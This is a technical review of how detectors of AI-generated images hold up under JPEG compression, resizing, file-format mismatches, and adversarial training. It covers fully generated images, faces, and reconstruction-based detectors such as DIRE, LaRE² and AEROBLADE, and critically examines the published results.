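| LGrad | 51.1% | 46.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% |
| CLIPDetection | 35.4% | 30.5% | 91.1% | 85.4% |
| CNNDetection | 8.1% | 6.9% | 99.0% | 98.2% |

Nine of the eleven detectors caught under 8% of the compressed fakes, mostly because they labelled almost every image real. SAFE missed 99.5% of the fakes, although its overall accuracy fell only from 79% to 50%. The two exceptions, LGrad and CLIPDetection, lost little but had overall accuracies of only 54% and 58% after compression. The paper's text describes CNNDetection as falling from 99.0% to 0.8%, but its table lists 99.0% as that detector's accuracy on clean real images and 0.8% as ResNet-50's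 on compressed fakes. CNNDetection lost very little to compression because it caught so few fakes before it.

Resizing can cause the opposite error, in which a detector flags real images as fake. Detectors accept images of a fixed size, so their operators must shrink or crop larger ones. Li and colleagues tested a version of SAFE whose training data also included images from the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. Shrinking images instead of cropping them raised the share of real images flagged as fake from 3.2% to 36.7%, while the share of fakes caught rose only from 63.0% to 66.5%.

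Detectors do better with more recent training data. In *DailyBench*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on the output of a modern generator, Qwen-Image, and tested them on images from seven recent generators, including the commercial systems Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image 2. JPEG compression at quality 75 had little effect on the accuracy of several of the best detectors. LTD, for example, scored 92.8% on clean images and 93.4% on compressed ones. At quality 50, LTD fell to 78.3%, and another detector, DDA, fell from 84.0% to 57.1%. Jiang and colleagues' own detector, FPD, had the highest accuracy both on clean images (96.0%) and at quality 50 (88.7%).

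Processing sometimes increased accuracy. Light blur, for example, raised the accuracy of the detector AIDE from 76.6% to 84.7%. Blur doesn't add evidence of forgery, so it more likely shifted AIDE's output scores so that the threshold separated real and fake images better, or affected real and fake images differently.

The smallest losses come from a test in *Learning Continuous Source Responses for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), which introduces a detector called CuRe. In the first stage of training, CuRe receives blends of a photograph and a generated image and has to estimate the proportion of each. The test used 20 of Li and colleagues' collections and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on real and fake images:

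| JPEG quality | UnivFD | DRCT | DDA | GAPL | CuRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.7% | 73.4% | 85.0% | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| 70 | 73.2% | 71.1% | 77.2% | 85.8% | 92.7% |
| 50 | 70.6% | 67.7% | 74.2% | 81.9% | 91.7% |
| 30 | 64.8% | 64.7% | 70.5% | 74.7% | 90.4% |

CuRe also stayed above 90% when the test images were resized to 0.5 or 1.5 times their original size, and when they were blurred with $\sigma=2$. GAPL was slightly better than CuRe on the half-size images but fell to 85.7% on the enlarged ones. CuRe shows that a detector can have high clean accuracy without losing as much under heavy compression as the other four did. The comparison doesn't show how much augmentation reduces clean accuracy, because the five detectors differ in network, training method and training data.

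### When photographs are JPEGs and fakes are PNGs

Many benchmarks take their photographs from collections of JPEG files and store generated images as PNGs, a lossless format. Suppose a detector labelled every image with JPEG traces real and every other image fake. Its clean accuracy on such a benchmark would be 100%, but if the test images were all JPEG-compressed, it would label everything real. It would appear to be an excellent detector with poor robustness, even though it had only ever detected JPEG compression.

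This resembles what happened to most of the detectors that Li and colleagues tested on compressed images, although the loss of genuine traces could produce the same pattern. There is some evidence that networks learn about compression. *Learning Continuous Source Responses for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* found that ordinary training on GenImage, a widely used benchmark with this mismatch, made a network's internal features separate images by JPEG quality. To prevent this, the generated images used to train CuRe were saved as JPEGs at quality 96.

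The mismatch can also make compression look helpful. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested detectors on 800 photographs and 700 fakes from GenImage. One detector used reconstruction error, with either of two networks, AlexNet or VGG-16, measuring the visual difference between an image and its reconstruction. They first compressed the images as they were, and then repeated the test after saving every image as a JPEG at quality 95. The figures are AUROC:

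| Network and formats | Before compression | JPEG quality 70 | JPEG quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, original formats | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.762 |
| AlexNet, matched formats | 0.749 | 0.753 | 0.760 |
| VGG-16, original formats | 0.825 | 0.794 | 0.776 |
| VGG-16, matched formats | 0.835 | 0.790 | 0.775 |

With the original formats, heavy compression appeared to improve the AlexNet version by 0.022. Zhou and Wang explain that the photographs had already been JPEG-compressed, so compressing them again changed them less than it changed the fakes. Matching the formats halved the gain to 0.011, and nearly all of the rest came from one generator, BigGAN, whose AUROC rose from 0.879 to 0.979. Zhou and Wang suspect that BigGAN's small, enlarged images react unusually to compression, but the test included only 100 of them. For the VGG-16 version, the loss from compression was 0.060 with matched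 formats but appeared to be only 0.049 with the original ones.

The gain also depended on image size. When Zhou and Wang cropped the images at their original resolution instead of resizing them, compression lowered the AlexNet version's AUROC from 0.735 to 0.693 even with the original formats.

Matching the file formats changed the scores before compression by no more than 0.01. These detectors do not train on real and fake examples, so they cannot learn that photographs are JPEGs. A trained detector can learn this, and its clean accuracy could depend much more on the formats. Saving every file at the same quality also does not fully remove the difference, because the photographs have then been compressed twice and the fakes once.

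### The clean cost on newer generators

Two later comparisons suggest that augmentation lowers accuracy. Using training data from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion, Li and colleagues measured a mean clean accuracy of 61.9% for plain ResNet-50 and 54.9% for CNNDetection, the same type of network trained with blur and compression. CNNDetection caught 11.6% of clean fakes and 17.2% of compressed ones, while plain ResNet-50 caught 27.9% and 0.1%. *FAIR* (Haque, Murshed and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on GenImage, with a mean accuracy of 72.1% for ResNet-50 and 64.2% for Wang and colleagues' method. The two detectors may also differ in other training settings, so neither comparison isolates the effect of augmentation.

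The difference in file format between real and generated images makes the gap on GenImage even harder to interpret. A plain ResNet-50 can gain accuracy by recognising JPEG files. Compressing some of the generated training images makes that clue less reliable, so the augmented detector may score lower without being any worse at recognising generated images. The format difference can also hide a real loss of detection ability, because a detector that still relies partly on file format will score well on clean images even if augmentation has made it ignore traces of image generation. Testing whether augmentation reduces detection ability therefore requires real and generated images in matching formats.

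Another part of the apparent loss of accuracy comes from the choice of threshold. On Li and colleagues' data, CNNDetection caught few fakes but labelled 98% of real images correctly. Measured by AP, which does not depend on a single threshold, it was only slightly behind ResNet-50 on clean images (67.0% against 69.3%) and ahead on compressed ones (63.7% against 60.1%). When both detectors were trained only on ProGAN images, however, the augmented one had a lower AP on clean images (57.6% against 62.5%) and also on compressed ones (54.4% against 56.2%), where augmentation was meant to help.

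Li and colleagues also trained five detectors with and without other kinds of augmentation, namely rotating images, changing their colours and masking parts of them. This is a more direct test, because each detector is compared with itself:

| Detector and augmentation | Fakes caught | Real images correct | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDetection, none | 71.5% | 73.3% | 75.6% |
| CLIPDetection, rotation | 54.9% | 86.1% | 75.7% |
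| FreqNet, none | 66.4% | 65.9% | 70.1% |
| FreqNet, colour changes | 36.8% | 89.7% | 70.2% |
| DFFreq, none | 51.5% | 89.6% | 75.7% |
| DFFreq, colour changes | 40.1% | 90.0% | 70.5% |

Rotation made CLIPDetection miss many more fakes, but it also reduced false alarms, and AP stayed the same. The same happened to FreqNet with colour changes. In both cases, lowering the threshold would probably recover most of the missed fakes, but it would also cause more false alarms. DFFreq missed more fakes with almost no reduction in false alarms, and its AP fell by five points, so a new threshold would not undo the loss.

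## Adversarial training of detectors for fully generated images

Augmentation does little against an adversary, so a developer who expects attacks has to consider adversarial training. On images that come entirely from a generator, the standard methods can destroy the detector. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, adversarially trained four detectors, most of which could afterwards barely tell a clean fake from a photograph. (This is a different group from the one that devised TRADES.)

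### Four detectors and three training methods

The experiment used two collections, each with 360,000 photographs and 360,000 generated images. All the fakes in the first came from ProGAN. The second was a sample of GenImage, whose fakes come from eight GANs and diffusion models. CNNSpot, also called CNNDetection, is the ResNet-50 trained with blur and compression. UnivFD takes its features from CLIP, FreqNet uses high-frequency patterns, and NPR uses the relations between neighbouring pixels.

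Zhang and colleagues trained each detector in three ways: with standard adversarial training, with TRADES, and with randomised adversarial training (RAT), which also adds random noise to the detector's weights. The perturbation budget was 8/255. They then ran six attacks on real and fake test images. The table gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under PGD, a common white-box attack.

| Detector and images | Ordinary training | Standard adversarial | TRADES | RAT |
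|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot, ProGAN | 99.9% / 0.0% | 50.6% / 49.9% | 50.1% / 6.5% | 50.2% / 0.9% |
| UnivFD, ProGAN | 98.8% / 0.0% | 69.6% / 0.0% | 95.5% / 0.0% | 98.3% / 0.2% |
| FreqNet, ProGAN | 95.8% / 0.1% | 57.8% / 45.3% | 50.6% / 8.4% | 50.7% / 0.5% |
| NPR, ProGAN | 95.7% / 0.2% | 51.5% / 51.5% | 51.5% / 16.2% | 50.8% / 0.4% |
| CNNSpot, GenImage | 95.5% / 0.0% | 50.7% / 49.7% | 55.2% / 9.4% | 50.0% / 0.7% |
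| UnivFD, GenImage | 91.8% / 0.0% | 49.7% / 0.7% | 56.8% / 0.0% | 51.8% / 15.9% |
| FreqNet, GenImage | 95.8% / 0.1% | 50.0% / 42.7% | 68.5% / 17.2% | 66.2% / 24.8% |
| NPR, GenImage | 95.4% / 0.3% | 61.7% / 52.5% | 51.5% / 50.6% | 60.1% / 19.5% |

Fourteen of the 24 hardened detectors had a clean accuracy between 49.7% and 51.8%, which is roughly chance. None scored above 52.5% under PGD. The best compromise was NPR with standard adversarial training on GenImage, which lost 34 points of clean accuracy and scored barely above chance under attack.

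UnivFD on ProGAN images was the main exception. It kept 95.5% clean accuracy with TRADES and 98.3% with RAT, but both versions still misclassified almost every image under PGD. AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines several attacks, reduced the TRADES version's accuracy to 0.06%. TRADES did help against C&W, an attack that limits the total change to an image instead of the change per pixel. Accuracy under that attack was 72%, compared with 0.05% for ordinary UnivFD.

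This may be because UnivFD usually trains only a final layer on top of CLIP's fixed features. Adversarial training can change how much weight that layer gives each feature, but it can't make the features themselves more stable.

Starting with an adversarially trained CLIP network didn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of UnivFD built on such networks, which other researchers had trained for general use with perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Both versions had a clean accuracy of 81% on ProGAN images, 18 points below the original UnivFD, and an accuracy of about 3% under PGD. The test was somewhat unfair because its budget of 8/255 was larger than either training budget.

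### Why 50% robust accuracy can be worthless

Standard adversarial training raised CNNSpot's accuracy under PGD from 0% to 49.9%. This is a smaller improvement than it appears, because a program that labels every image real scores 50% on equal numbers of photographs and fakes, with or without an attack.

Several of the hardened detectors seem to give every image the same label. NPR scored exactly 51.5% both on clean ProGAN images and under three of the six attacks. A CNNSpot model trained with a budget of 4/255 scored 50.87% on clean images and at each of three attack budgets. A detector that always gave the same answer would get this score every time if 50.87% of the test images belonged to one class. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) similarly reports that attacks which lowered the accuracy of reconstruction-based detectors to about 50% had made them assign a single label.

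Robust accuracy is only informative next to clean accuracy. A detector with 50% robust accuracy and 95% clean accuracy would classify half of the attacked images correctly and still be useful on images that are not attacked.

The TRADES and RAT versions of CNNSpot failed in another way. Their accuracy was at chance on clean images but far below chance under PGD, so the attack was changing their answers. Zhang and colleagues found that an adversarially trained detector gave real and fake images nearly identical scores. If all of those scores lie just on one side of the threshold, the detector gives every clean image the same label, but an attacker can push almost any image's score across the threshold.

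### The mutual-information explanation

Under standard adversarial training, the detectors' loss stayed near 0.69, or $\ln 2$, which is the loss of a detector that gives every image a 50% probability of being fake. With TRADES, the loss sometimes fell slightly, but neither clean nor robust accuracy on held-out images improved, and an automatic rule ended the training early.

Zhang and colleagues explain this with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $Y$ be the label and $Z$ the features that a detector extracts from a clean image. Then

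$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid Z),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the features, and $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With equal numbers of real and fake images, $H(Y)$ is $\ln 2$. Features that identify every fake therefore have a mutual information of 0.69 with the label, and useless features have zero.

Ordinary training raises $I(Z;Y)$. Adversarial training uses perturbed images, whose features are $\tilde{Z} = Z + \Delta Z$, so it tries to raise $I(\tilde{Z};Y)$ instead. Zhang and colleagues split this quantity in two:

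$$I(\tilde{Z};Y) \approx I(Z;Y) + I(\Delta Z;Y\mid Z).$$

The first part is the information about the label in the clean features. The second part is the additional information in the shift $\Delta Z$. The shift can carry information because the attack depends on the true label, pushing fakes towards "real" and photographs towards "fake". On their account, the two parts compete, and training on perturbed images sacrifices the information in the clean features. Real and fake images then become mixed in the feature space, which they call feature entanglement.

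To test this, they adversarially trained a ResNet-50 and estimated all three quantities at every step. On generated images, the clean part fluctuated around zero without rising. The perturbation part also stayed low, so the total remained close to zero.

As a control, they trained the same network in the same way to tell dogs from cats. The perturbation part again stayed low, but the network did not collapse. This rules out both a general fault in their training procedure and the use of only two classes as the cause of the collapse. In networks with ordinary training, perturbations of the same size moved the features of real and generated images further than those of dogs and cats, even at small budgets. Both results fit the model of weak and strong features.

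### Gaps in the explanation

The equation above would be exact if the left side contained the pair $(Z, \Delta Z)$ instead of their sum. Zhang and colleagues assume that the sum carries about as much information as the pair, but this can be badly wrong. Suppose a single feature equals +1 for every fake and −1 for every photograph, and an attack moves it to 0 in both cases. The left side is then zero, because the perturbed feature is the same for every image. On the right side, the clean part is 0.69 and the perturbation part is zero, because $\Delta Z$ adds no information once $Z$ is known. The formula is therefore off by 0.69, all of the information in the clean feature, in the case where the attack succeeds completely.

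The same problem also arises more generally. True conditional mutual information is never negative, so the formula implies that perturbed images carry at least as much information about the label as clean ones, which would mean that no attack could remove evidence.

The mutual information curves also can't show what caused the failure to train, because they only express the detector's loss in other units. Mutual information is hard to compute directly, so Zhang and colleagues estimated it from that loss. Their clean part is $\ln 2$ minus the loss on clean images, and their perturbation part is the clean loss minus the loss on perturbed images. If these losses were 0.1 and 0.5, the perturbation part would be −0.4, but the quantity it is meant to estimate can't be negative. A clean part of zero just means that the clean loss was about 0.69.

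A loss of 0.69 doesn't prove that the features contained no evidence, because the final layer may not have used it. Zhang and colleagues' plots of the features support their view, since real and fake images overlapped in them. Their claim that the clean and perturbation parts compete has less support. If the parts competed, we would expect one to rise as the other fell, but on generated images both stayed near zero.

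An earlier paper, *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection* (Diao, Zhai and colleagues, 2024), reported the collapse of CNNSpot and UnivFD under standard adversarial training and TRADES, but suggested a different cause. In its explanation, a detector first overfits to low-level traces, and these brittle features then break down under adversarial training. If so, clean accuracy should rise before it falls, but the information curves that Zhang and colleagues describe never rose. The two papers share several authors and their figures for these detectors match after rounding, so the earlier paper isn't an independent replication.

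### The budget and the optimiser

A loss that stays at $\ln 2$ can mean either that no detector can do better within the budget or that a better detector exists and training failed to find it. The collapse is a fundamental limit only in the first case.

A detector with a single feature illustrates the first case. Let the feature be $+m$ for fakes and $-m$ for photographs, and let $w$ be the weight that the detector gives it. An attacker who can move the feature by $\epsilon$ raises the loss on every image to

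$$\ln\!\left(1 + e^{-wm + |w|\epsilon}\right).$$

If $\epsilon$ is larger than $m$, the exponent is positive for every weight except zero. The loss is therefore lowest at $w=0$, where it equals $\ln 2$ and the classifier gives the same answer for every image. Adversarial training has worked as intended here, because ignoring the evidence is the best policy against this attacker. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) proved more generally that a large enough budget makes a constant answer optimal for any linear classifier.

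Their proof does not extend to deep networks, but large budgets caused similar problems in their experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs. It was harder for training to leave the poor region where it starts, and some networks ended up giving the same answer for every image. One reason is that a tiny change in the weights can abruptly change the worst perturbation for an image. The direction in which training should move then changes abruptly too, and larger budgets allow larger jumps.

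To check whether a smaller budget would help, Zhang and colleagues repeated standard adversarial training of CNNSpot on ProGAN images at 4/255, 2/255 and 1/255, but clean accuracy stayed between 50.7% and 50.9%. TRADES gave about 49% at 4/255 and 2/255. A budget of 1/255 is one brightness step, so if the collapse reflects a true limit, ProGAN images contain almost no evidence larger than that.

This is hard to believe, because the 2019 experiment with blur and compression showed that some of ProGAN's traces are coarse, and people can spot mistakes in many of its pictures. In the model of weak and strong features, adversarial training should leave a detector with the accuracy of its strong features, which for ProGAN should be well above 50%. Carlini and Farid defeated this kind of detector with one-step changes, but the detector they attacked had never been forced to rely on strong features.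 A failure of training therefore seems more likely than a fundamental limit at 1/255, though the question is more open at 8/255.

Liu and colleagues found that starting with a small budget and raising it in cycles during training gave better robust accuracy than a fixed budget and made the result less sensitive to the learning rate. The runs at smaller budgets did not test such a schedule, because each used a single budget throughout. A more informative experiment would start from a working detector, raise the budget gradually from a fraction of a brightness step, and record where clean accuracy begins to fall. If accuracy fell abruptly, at a budget that changed with the training settings, that would suggest the optimiser was the cause. If it fell at the same budget whatever the settings, a limit in the images would be more plausible.

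Standard adversarial training uses only perturbed images, but the lack of clean ones does not seem to explain its failures here. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) found that training entirely without clean images gave the strongest robustness on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects and animals. TRADES has a separate term for clean images and still collapsed on most of the forensic tasks.

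### Small images and faces

Adversarial training of face-swap detectors has not generally caused this collapse, and some detectors of fully generated images have avoided it as well. Zou (2023), in *Towards Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection*, worked with CIFAKE, a collection that pairs the CIFAR-10 photographs with Stable Diffusion images of the same ten kinds of object. All are 32 pixels a side. Zou hardened a small network, ResNet-18, with a fast version of adversarial training and attacked it with a budget of 0.033, or just over 8/255:

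| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial | 82.9% | 58.5% |
| Rotated and shifted images | 86.0% | 5.9% |
| Rotated and shifted images, plus adversarial | 82.4% | 56.1% |

Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by 1.5 points in the first pair of rows and 3.6 in the second. Robust accuracy was only six to nine points above chance, but the detector still worked on clean images. The small size of the images may explain the difference from CNNSpot. Small images contain little fine texture, which would also account for the modest 84.4% accuracy before adversarial training. A detector that already depends on coarser differences, such as colour and composition, has less accuracy to lose from adversarial training.

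Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection*, got much better results on faces. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, on three collections of photographed faces and two of generated ones. Every training batch contained clean images and perturbed copies of them. On four of the five collections, the adversarially trained detectors kept at least 98.9% clean accuracy, and their accuracy under a white-box attack rose from 0% to between 89% and nearly 100%. On the fifth, a set of Stable Diffusion faces called SDFace, the ResNet's miss rate on clean fakes rose from 0.02% to 17.5%, and the transformer's from 0.15% to 15%. The paper gives no figure for the perturbation budget, so it is unclear whether the attack was as strong as the 8/255 attacks on the other detectors.

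Sun and colleagues also tested images other than faces, and the detector collapsed again. On a collection of ImageNet photographs and diffusion images, the ResNet's clean accuracy fell from 99.3% to 67.6%. Its accuracy under attack was also 67.6%, and they confirm that it had begun to give fixed answers. Because they are a separate group, their result is better evidence that the collapse is real than the overlapping papers are. Their ResNet results for a second non-face collection are probably a copying error, since they match those for a set of faces digit for digit.

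Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. They argue that faces follow a fixed pattern, which makes inconsistencies easier to learn than in pictures with many objects, backgrounds and kinds of lighting. Another possible explanation is that the face collections came from different sources and may differ in framing, sharpness or background. Such differences would survive a small perturbation, and a detector could use them to recognise each collection without learning much about forgery. ProGAN's fakes, by contrast, imitate the same categories of scene as the real photographs in the dataset.

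Results on unfamiliar collections fit this second reading. Sun and colleagues trained the ResNet on one set of photographs and one set of fakes, then tested it on the other three sets without perturbing the images. Converted into the share of images that the detector labelled fake, their figures are:

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW (real), SFHQ (fake) | CelebA (real) | 5.7% | 98.4% |
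| LFW (real), SFHQ (fake) | Selfie (real) | 58.6% | 89.0% |
| LFW (real), SFHQ (fake) | SDFace (fake) | 86.9% | 99.4% |
| CelebA (real), SDFace (fake) | LFW (real) | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| CelebA (real), SDFace (fake) | Selfie (real) | 71.2% | 8.0% |
| CelebA (real), SDFace (fake) | SFHQ (fake) | 100.0% | 1.5% |

The hardened detector classified nearly every unfamiliar face as fake after the first kind of training and nearly every one as real after the second. The transformer's outputs were less uniform, but after the first kind of training it classified 76% of the CelebA photographs as fake and only 54% of the SDFace fakes. Testing these detectors only on the collections they were trained on would have shown high accuracy and good robustness. The errors would have appeared only on faces from other sources.

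## Adversarial training of detectors that rely on reconstruction error

Adversarial training has also greatly reduced the clean accuracy of some reconstruction-based detectors without making them robust. These detectors pass an image through a generative model and back, then measure what changes. *AEROBLADE* (Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer, 2024) explains why generated images usually change less. The model's own images are already within the limited range it can produce, but a photograph usually isn't, so the model replaces the photograph with the closest image it can produce.

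### DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, use a complete diffusion model for the round trip. (They are a different group from the one that developed CNNDetection.) Their method, DIRE, first runs the model's steps backwards to turn an image $x$ into noise, then forwards to rebuild the image. If $I$ is the first process and $R$ the second, the detector computes

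$$\text{DIRE}(x) = |x - R(I(x))|$$

at every pixel. The result is an error map the size of the image, and a ResNet-50 learns to label these maps as real or fake.

DIRE's published accuracy averaged 99.9% on eight diffusion models and did not fall under blur or JPEG compression. Ricker and colleagues found that file formats probably explain much of this. In the published data, the error maps of photographs were JPEGs and those of generated images were PNGs. When they saved both as JPEGs, the accuracy of the released detectors fell from nearly 100% to about 50%. They then took 1,000 error maps, all from generated images, and converted half of them to JPEG. The detectors labelled the JPEG half real and the PNG half fake with at least 99.7% accuracy.

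LaRE² (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2024) works on an image's compact code instead of its pixels. It adds noise to the code and has a diffusion model predict that noise in a single step. The squared error of the prediction, averaged over four random draws of noise, forms the error map. LaRE² is eight times as fast as DIRE, which takes over two seconds per image.

LaRE²'s classifier also receives the image, which makes its results harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues trained several versions of the classifier on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested them on eight generators. Average accuracy was 66.2% with the error map alone, 73.1% with the image alone and 84.5% with both. On images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version that received only the image reached 100% accuracy.

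AEROBLADE reconstructs each image using only the encoder and decoder, without the diffusion steps, as in the formula for $\Delta(x)$ at the start of the report. Ricker and colleagues computed the error with three autoencoders (encoder-decoder pairs) and kept the lowest. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the method caught between 96% and 99.9% of the fakes from each of seven generators. Adding many diffusion steps between encoding and decoding made detection worse.

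### Accuracy after adversarial training

*Fragile Reconstruction* tested all three detectors on four generators: ADM, Stable Diffusion 1.5, VQDM and FLUX. The dataset for each generator had 80,000 training images and 10,000 test images, half of them ImageNet photographs and half generated. DIRE had near-perfect clean accuracy on images from the generator it was trained on. A white-box attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced every detector's accuracy to nearly 0%.

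They then adversarially trained DIRE and LaRE² and repeated the attack. AEROBLADE has no classifier to train.

| Generator | DIRE, clean | DIRE, attacked | LaRE², clean | LaRE², attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 64.4% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 23.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.4% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 27.9% |
| VQDM | 76.4% | 3.4% | 75.5% | 38.5% |
| FLUX | 85.6% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 90.3% |

Adversarial training lowered DIRE's clean accuracy by roughly 14 to 36 percentage points and barely improved its robustness. LaRE² became more robust on every generator, but its accuracy under attack was still below chance (50%) on three of them. If its clean accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was originally close to the 100% that Luo and colleagues measured, adversarial training lowered it by about 24 points.

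FLUX is the exception. LaRE² lost at most 1.9 points of clean accuracy on FLUX and still classified nine in ten attacked images correctly, far better than any of the 24 hardened detectors did in the experiment on ProGAN and GenImage. One possible reason is that FLUX's pictures differ from ImageNet photographs in coarse ways, such as colour or sharpness, that a change of 8/255 can't hide.

DIRE may have lost more clean accuracy than adversarial training requires. The researchers trained each detector with 16 combinations of attack budget and length and reported the version with the highest robust accuracy on validation images. If nearly all the DIRE versions had robust accuracy near zero, the choice among them was almost random, and another version might have kept more clean accuracy.

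### Perturbations as large as the signal

The explanation in *Fragile Reconstruction* is a low signal-to-noise ratio, meaning that the perturbation is large compared with the evidence. An error map is the small difference between two similar pictures. Suppose that an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ and the diffusion model removes it during reconstruction, as it would remove noise. The rebuilt picture then stays the same, but the difference becomes

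$$(x+\delta) - R(I(x+\delta)) \approx \big(x - R(I(x))\big) + \delta.$$

The error map is the difference between the input image and its reconstruction, so an adversarial perturbation cancels only if the model reproduces it faithfully. A model that removes noise well leaves the whole perturbation in the error map and so gives no protection.

To measure the effect, the researchers divided the change in a detector's features by the features' original size:

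$$\rho(x) = \frac{\|\phi(x_{\text{adv}}) - \phi(x)\|_2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the error map (for AEROBLADE, a single distance) and $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the perturbed image. If an image and its reconstruction differ by nine brightness steps at every pixel, and an attack changes each difference by eight, $\rho$ is 0.89.

For DIRE, the average $\rho$ was about 0.9 on all four generators, so the perturbation was nearly as large as the signal. It was lower for LaRE², especially on FLUX, where hardening worked best. Unlike the mutual-information estimates for ordinary detectors, $\rho$ does not come from the training loss, so it is more independent evidence about why training failed.

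However, $\rho$ compares the perturbation with the whole feature, although detection depends on the difference between real and fake. Suppose AEROBLADE gives a fake an error of 0.01 and a photograph an error of 0.03, and the threshold is 0.02. Moving either image to the threshold changes its error by 0.01, but $\rho$ is 1 for the fake and 0.33 for the photograph. An attack can also raise a fake's error without limit, while a photograph's error can't fall below zero. This is why the measured values for AEROBLADE were far higher on fakes. It would be better to compare the perturbation with the distance between the two classes, as in Saberi and colleagues' upper bound on AUROC.

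The difference in results between DIRE and LaRE² may also come from how they were trained. Running a diffusion model for every training perturbation is very slow, so the researchers perturbed DIRE's finished error maps instead of the images. For LaRE², they perturbed the images but ignored the error map when choosing the perturbations. The final attack targeted each detector as a whole, so DIRE was tested on a kind of change it had not been trained on.

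Alternatively, LaRE² may have become robust through its image input. Adversarial training also reduced LaRE²'s $\rho$, which *Fragile Reconstruction* presents as a sign that training limits how far an attacker can move the features. But training changed only the classifier, not the diffusion model that produces the error map, so the error map was just as easy to disturb as before. Different perturbations must therefore have become more effective, perhaps ones aimed at the image input. Testing LaRE² without that input would help separate the two explanations.

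### DIRE's better results on faces

Sun and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about DIRE. On their five face collections, adversarial training gave it nearly 100% accuracy on both clean and attacked images. On the ImageNet photographs and diffusion images, where their adversarially trained ResNet had collapsed, the same training lowered DIRE's clean accuracy only from 99.3% to 98.7% and raised its accuracy under attack from 74.9% to 98.1%.

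Sun and colleagues' attack was probably much weaker than the one in *Fragile Reconstruction*, which took the reconstruction into account. According to their published algorithm, Sun and colleagues chose each perturbation for its effect on the classifier and computed the reconstruction error only afterwards. This would explain why DIRE, before any hardening, kept between 39% and 99.7% accuracy under attack in their experiment on faces but almost none in *Fragile Reconstruction*.

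On a second collection of non-face images, the adversarially trained DIRE classified 57.0% of clean images and 99.4% of attacked images correctly. A successful attack would have lowered accuracy. The perturbations depended on each image's true label, so the detector may have learned to recognise the label from the perturbation. The result is hard to explain in any other way.

### What purification removes

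Purification defends a detector without changing it. It adds noise to an image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, which should also remove an adversarial perturbation. *Fragile Reconstruction* purified each set of images with the same generator that had made its fakes. It varied the noise from 1% to 10% of the generator's full schedule, but in most settings accuracy on attacked images stayed near 50%.

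Purification also reduced accuracy on images that had not been attacked, to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE. A purified photograph is partly the output of a diffusion model, so the model can reproduce it more accurately, which shrinks the difference that the detectors measure.

The researchers also suggest that perturbations made to survive reconstruction will survive purification, because the two processes are similar. This may be true of DIRE, but it can't explain the failure of AEROBLADE, which involves no diffusion steps. The damage to clean images is enough to explain all three failures, since the detectors would still be at most about 63% accurate if every perturbation were removed.

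### Detectors without a classifier

In August 2026, Demchenko and colleagues tested whether detectors without a classifier are harder to attack, since the attacker has no trained decision boundary to target. They tested AEROBLADE and two later detectors, HFI and RDD. HFI subtracts the reconstruction error of a blurred copy, so smooth backgrounds count for less. RDD also compares the image with a rotated copy, since rotation makes fakes harder to reconstruct but has little effect on photographs.

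The test set contained 300 perturbed fakes from Midjourney, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 100 unchanged photographs. The perturbations raised the fakes' reconstruction error until it resembled that of photographs. The detectors' AUROC generally fell to 0.5 or below at a perturbation budget of 3/255 or 4/255. RDD was slightly more robust than the other detectors. Perturbations made with one autoencoder also worked against detectors that used another. Light JPEG compression restored a little of the lost performance, but heavier compression did not.

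These results are consistent with the signal-to-noise account, because three or four brightness steps were enough to hide the difference between real and fake. They also show that developers have few ways to harden such a detector. Adversarial training would require adding a classifier or retraining the autoencoder, and a retrained autoencoder might no longer match the generator whose images it is meant to recognise.

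Changing the measurement may be more promising. The full version of RDD also measures how well a diffusion model can denoise an image's code. On 100 Midjourney images, this part of the score became more informative as the perturbations grew, because they moved the fakes away from what the model could reproduce. It weakened one of the two attacks considerably but had less effect on the other. A related detector, presented in *ADRD* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), adds its own perturbation to each image and measures how much the reconstruction changes in response, instead of how large the error is. The paper reports that this measurement helps to identify diffusion images on several benchmarks.

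### What the account predicts for other traces

The signal-to-noise account can be extended to other forensic traces. A detector that relies on a faint pattern has to add up evidence from many pixels, as with the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' task. If the pattern has strength $a$ at each of $N$ pixels, it stands out from random noise of size $s$ by a factor of

$$\frac{a\sqrt{N}}{s}.$$

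An attacker can oppose the pattern at every pixel, so a budget of $a$ is enough to cancel it, however large the image is.

A pattern of one brightness step in a 256 by 256 pixel image stands out from random noise of eight steps by a factor of 32, but an attacker can remove it by changing each pixel by one step. This contrast fits DIRE's results on FLUX images, where its accuracy stayed at about 85% under random noise with a budget of 8/255 but fell to nearly 0% under attack. It also means that higher resolution can improve clean accuracy without making a faint trace more robust.

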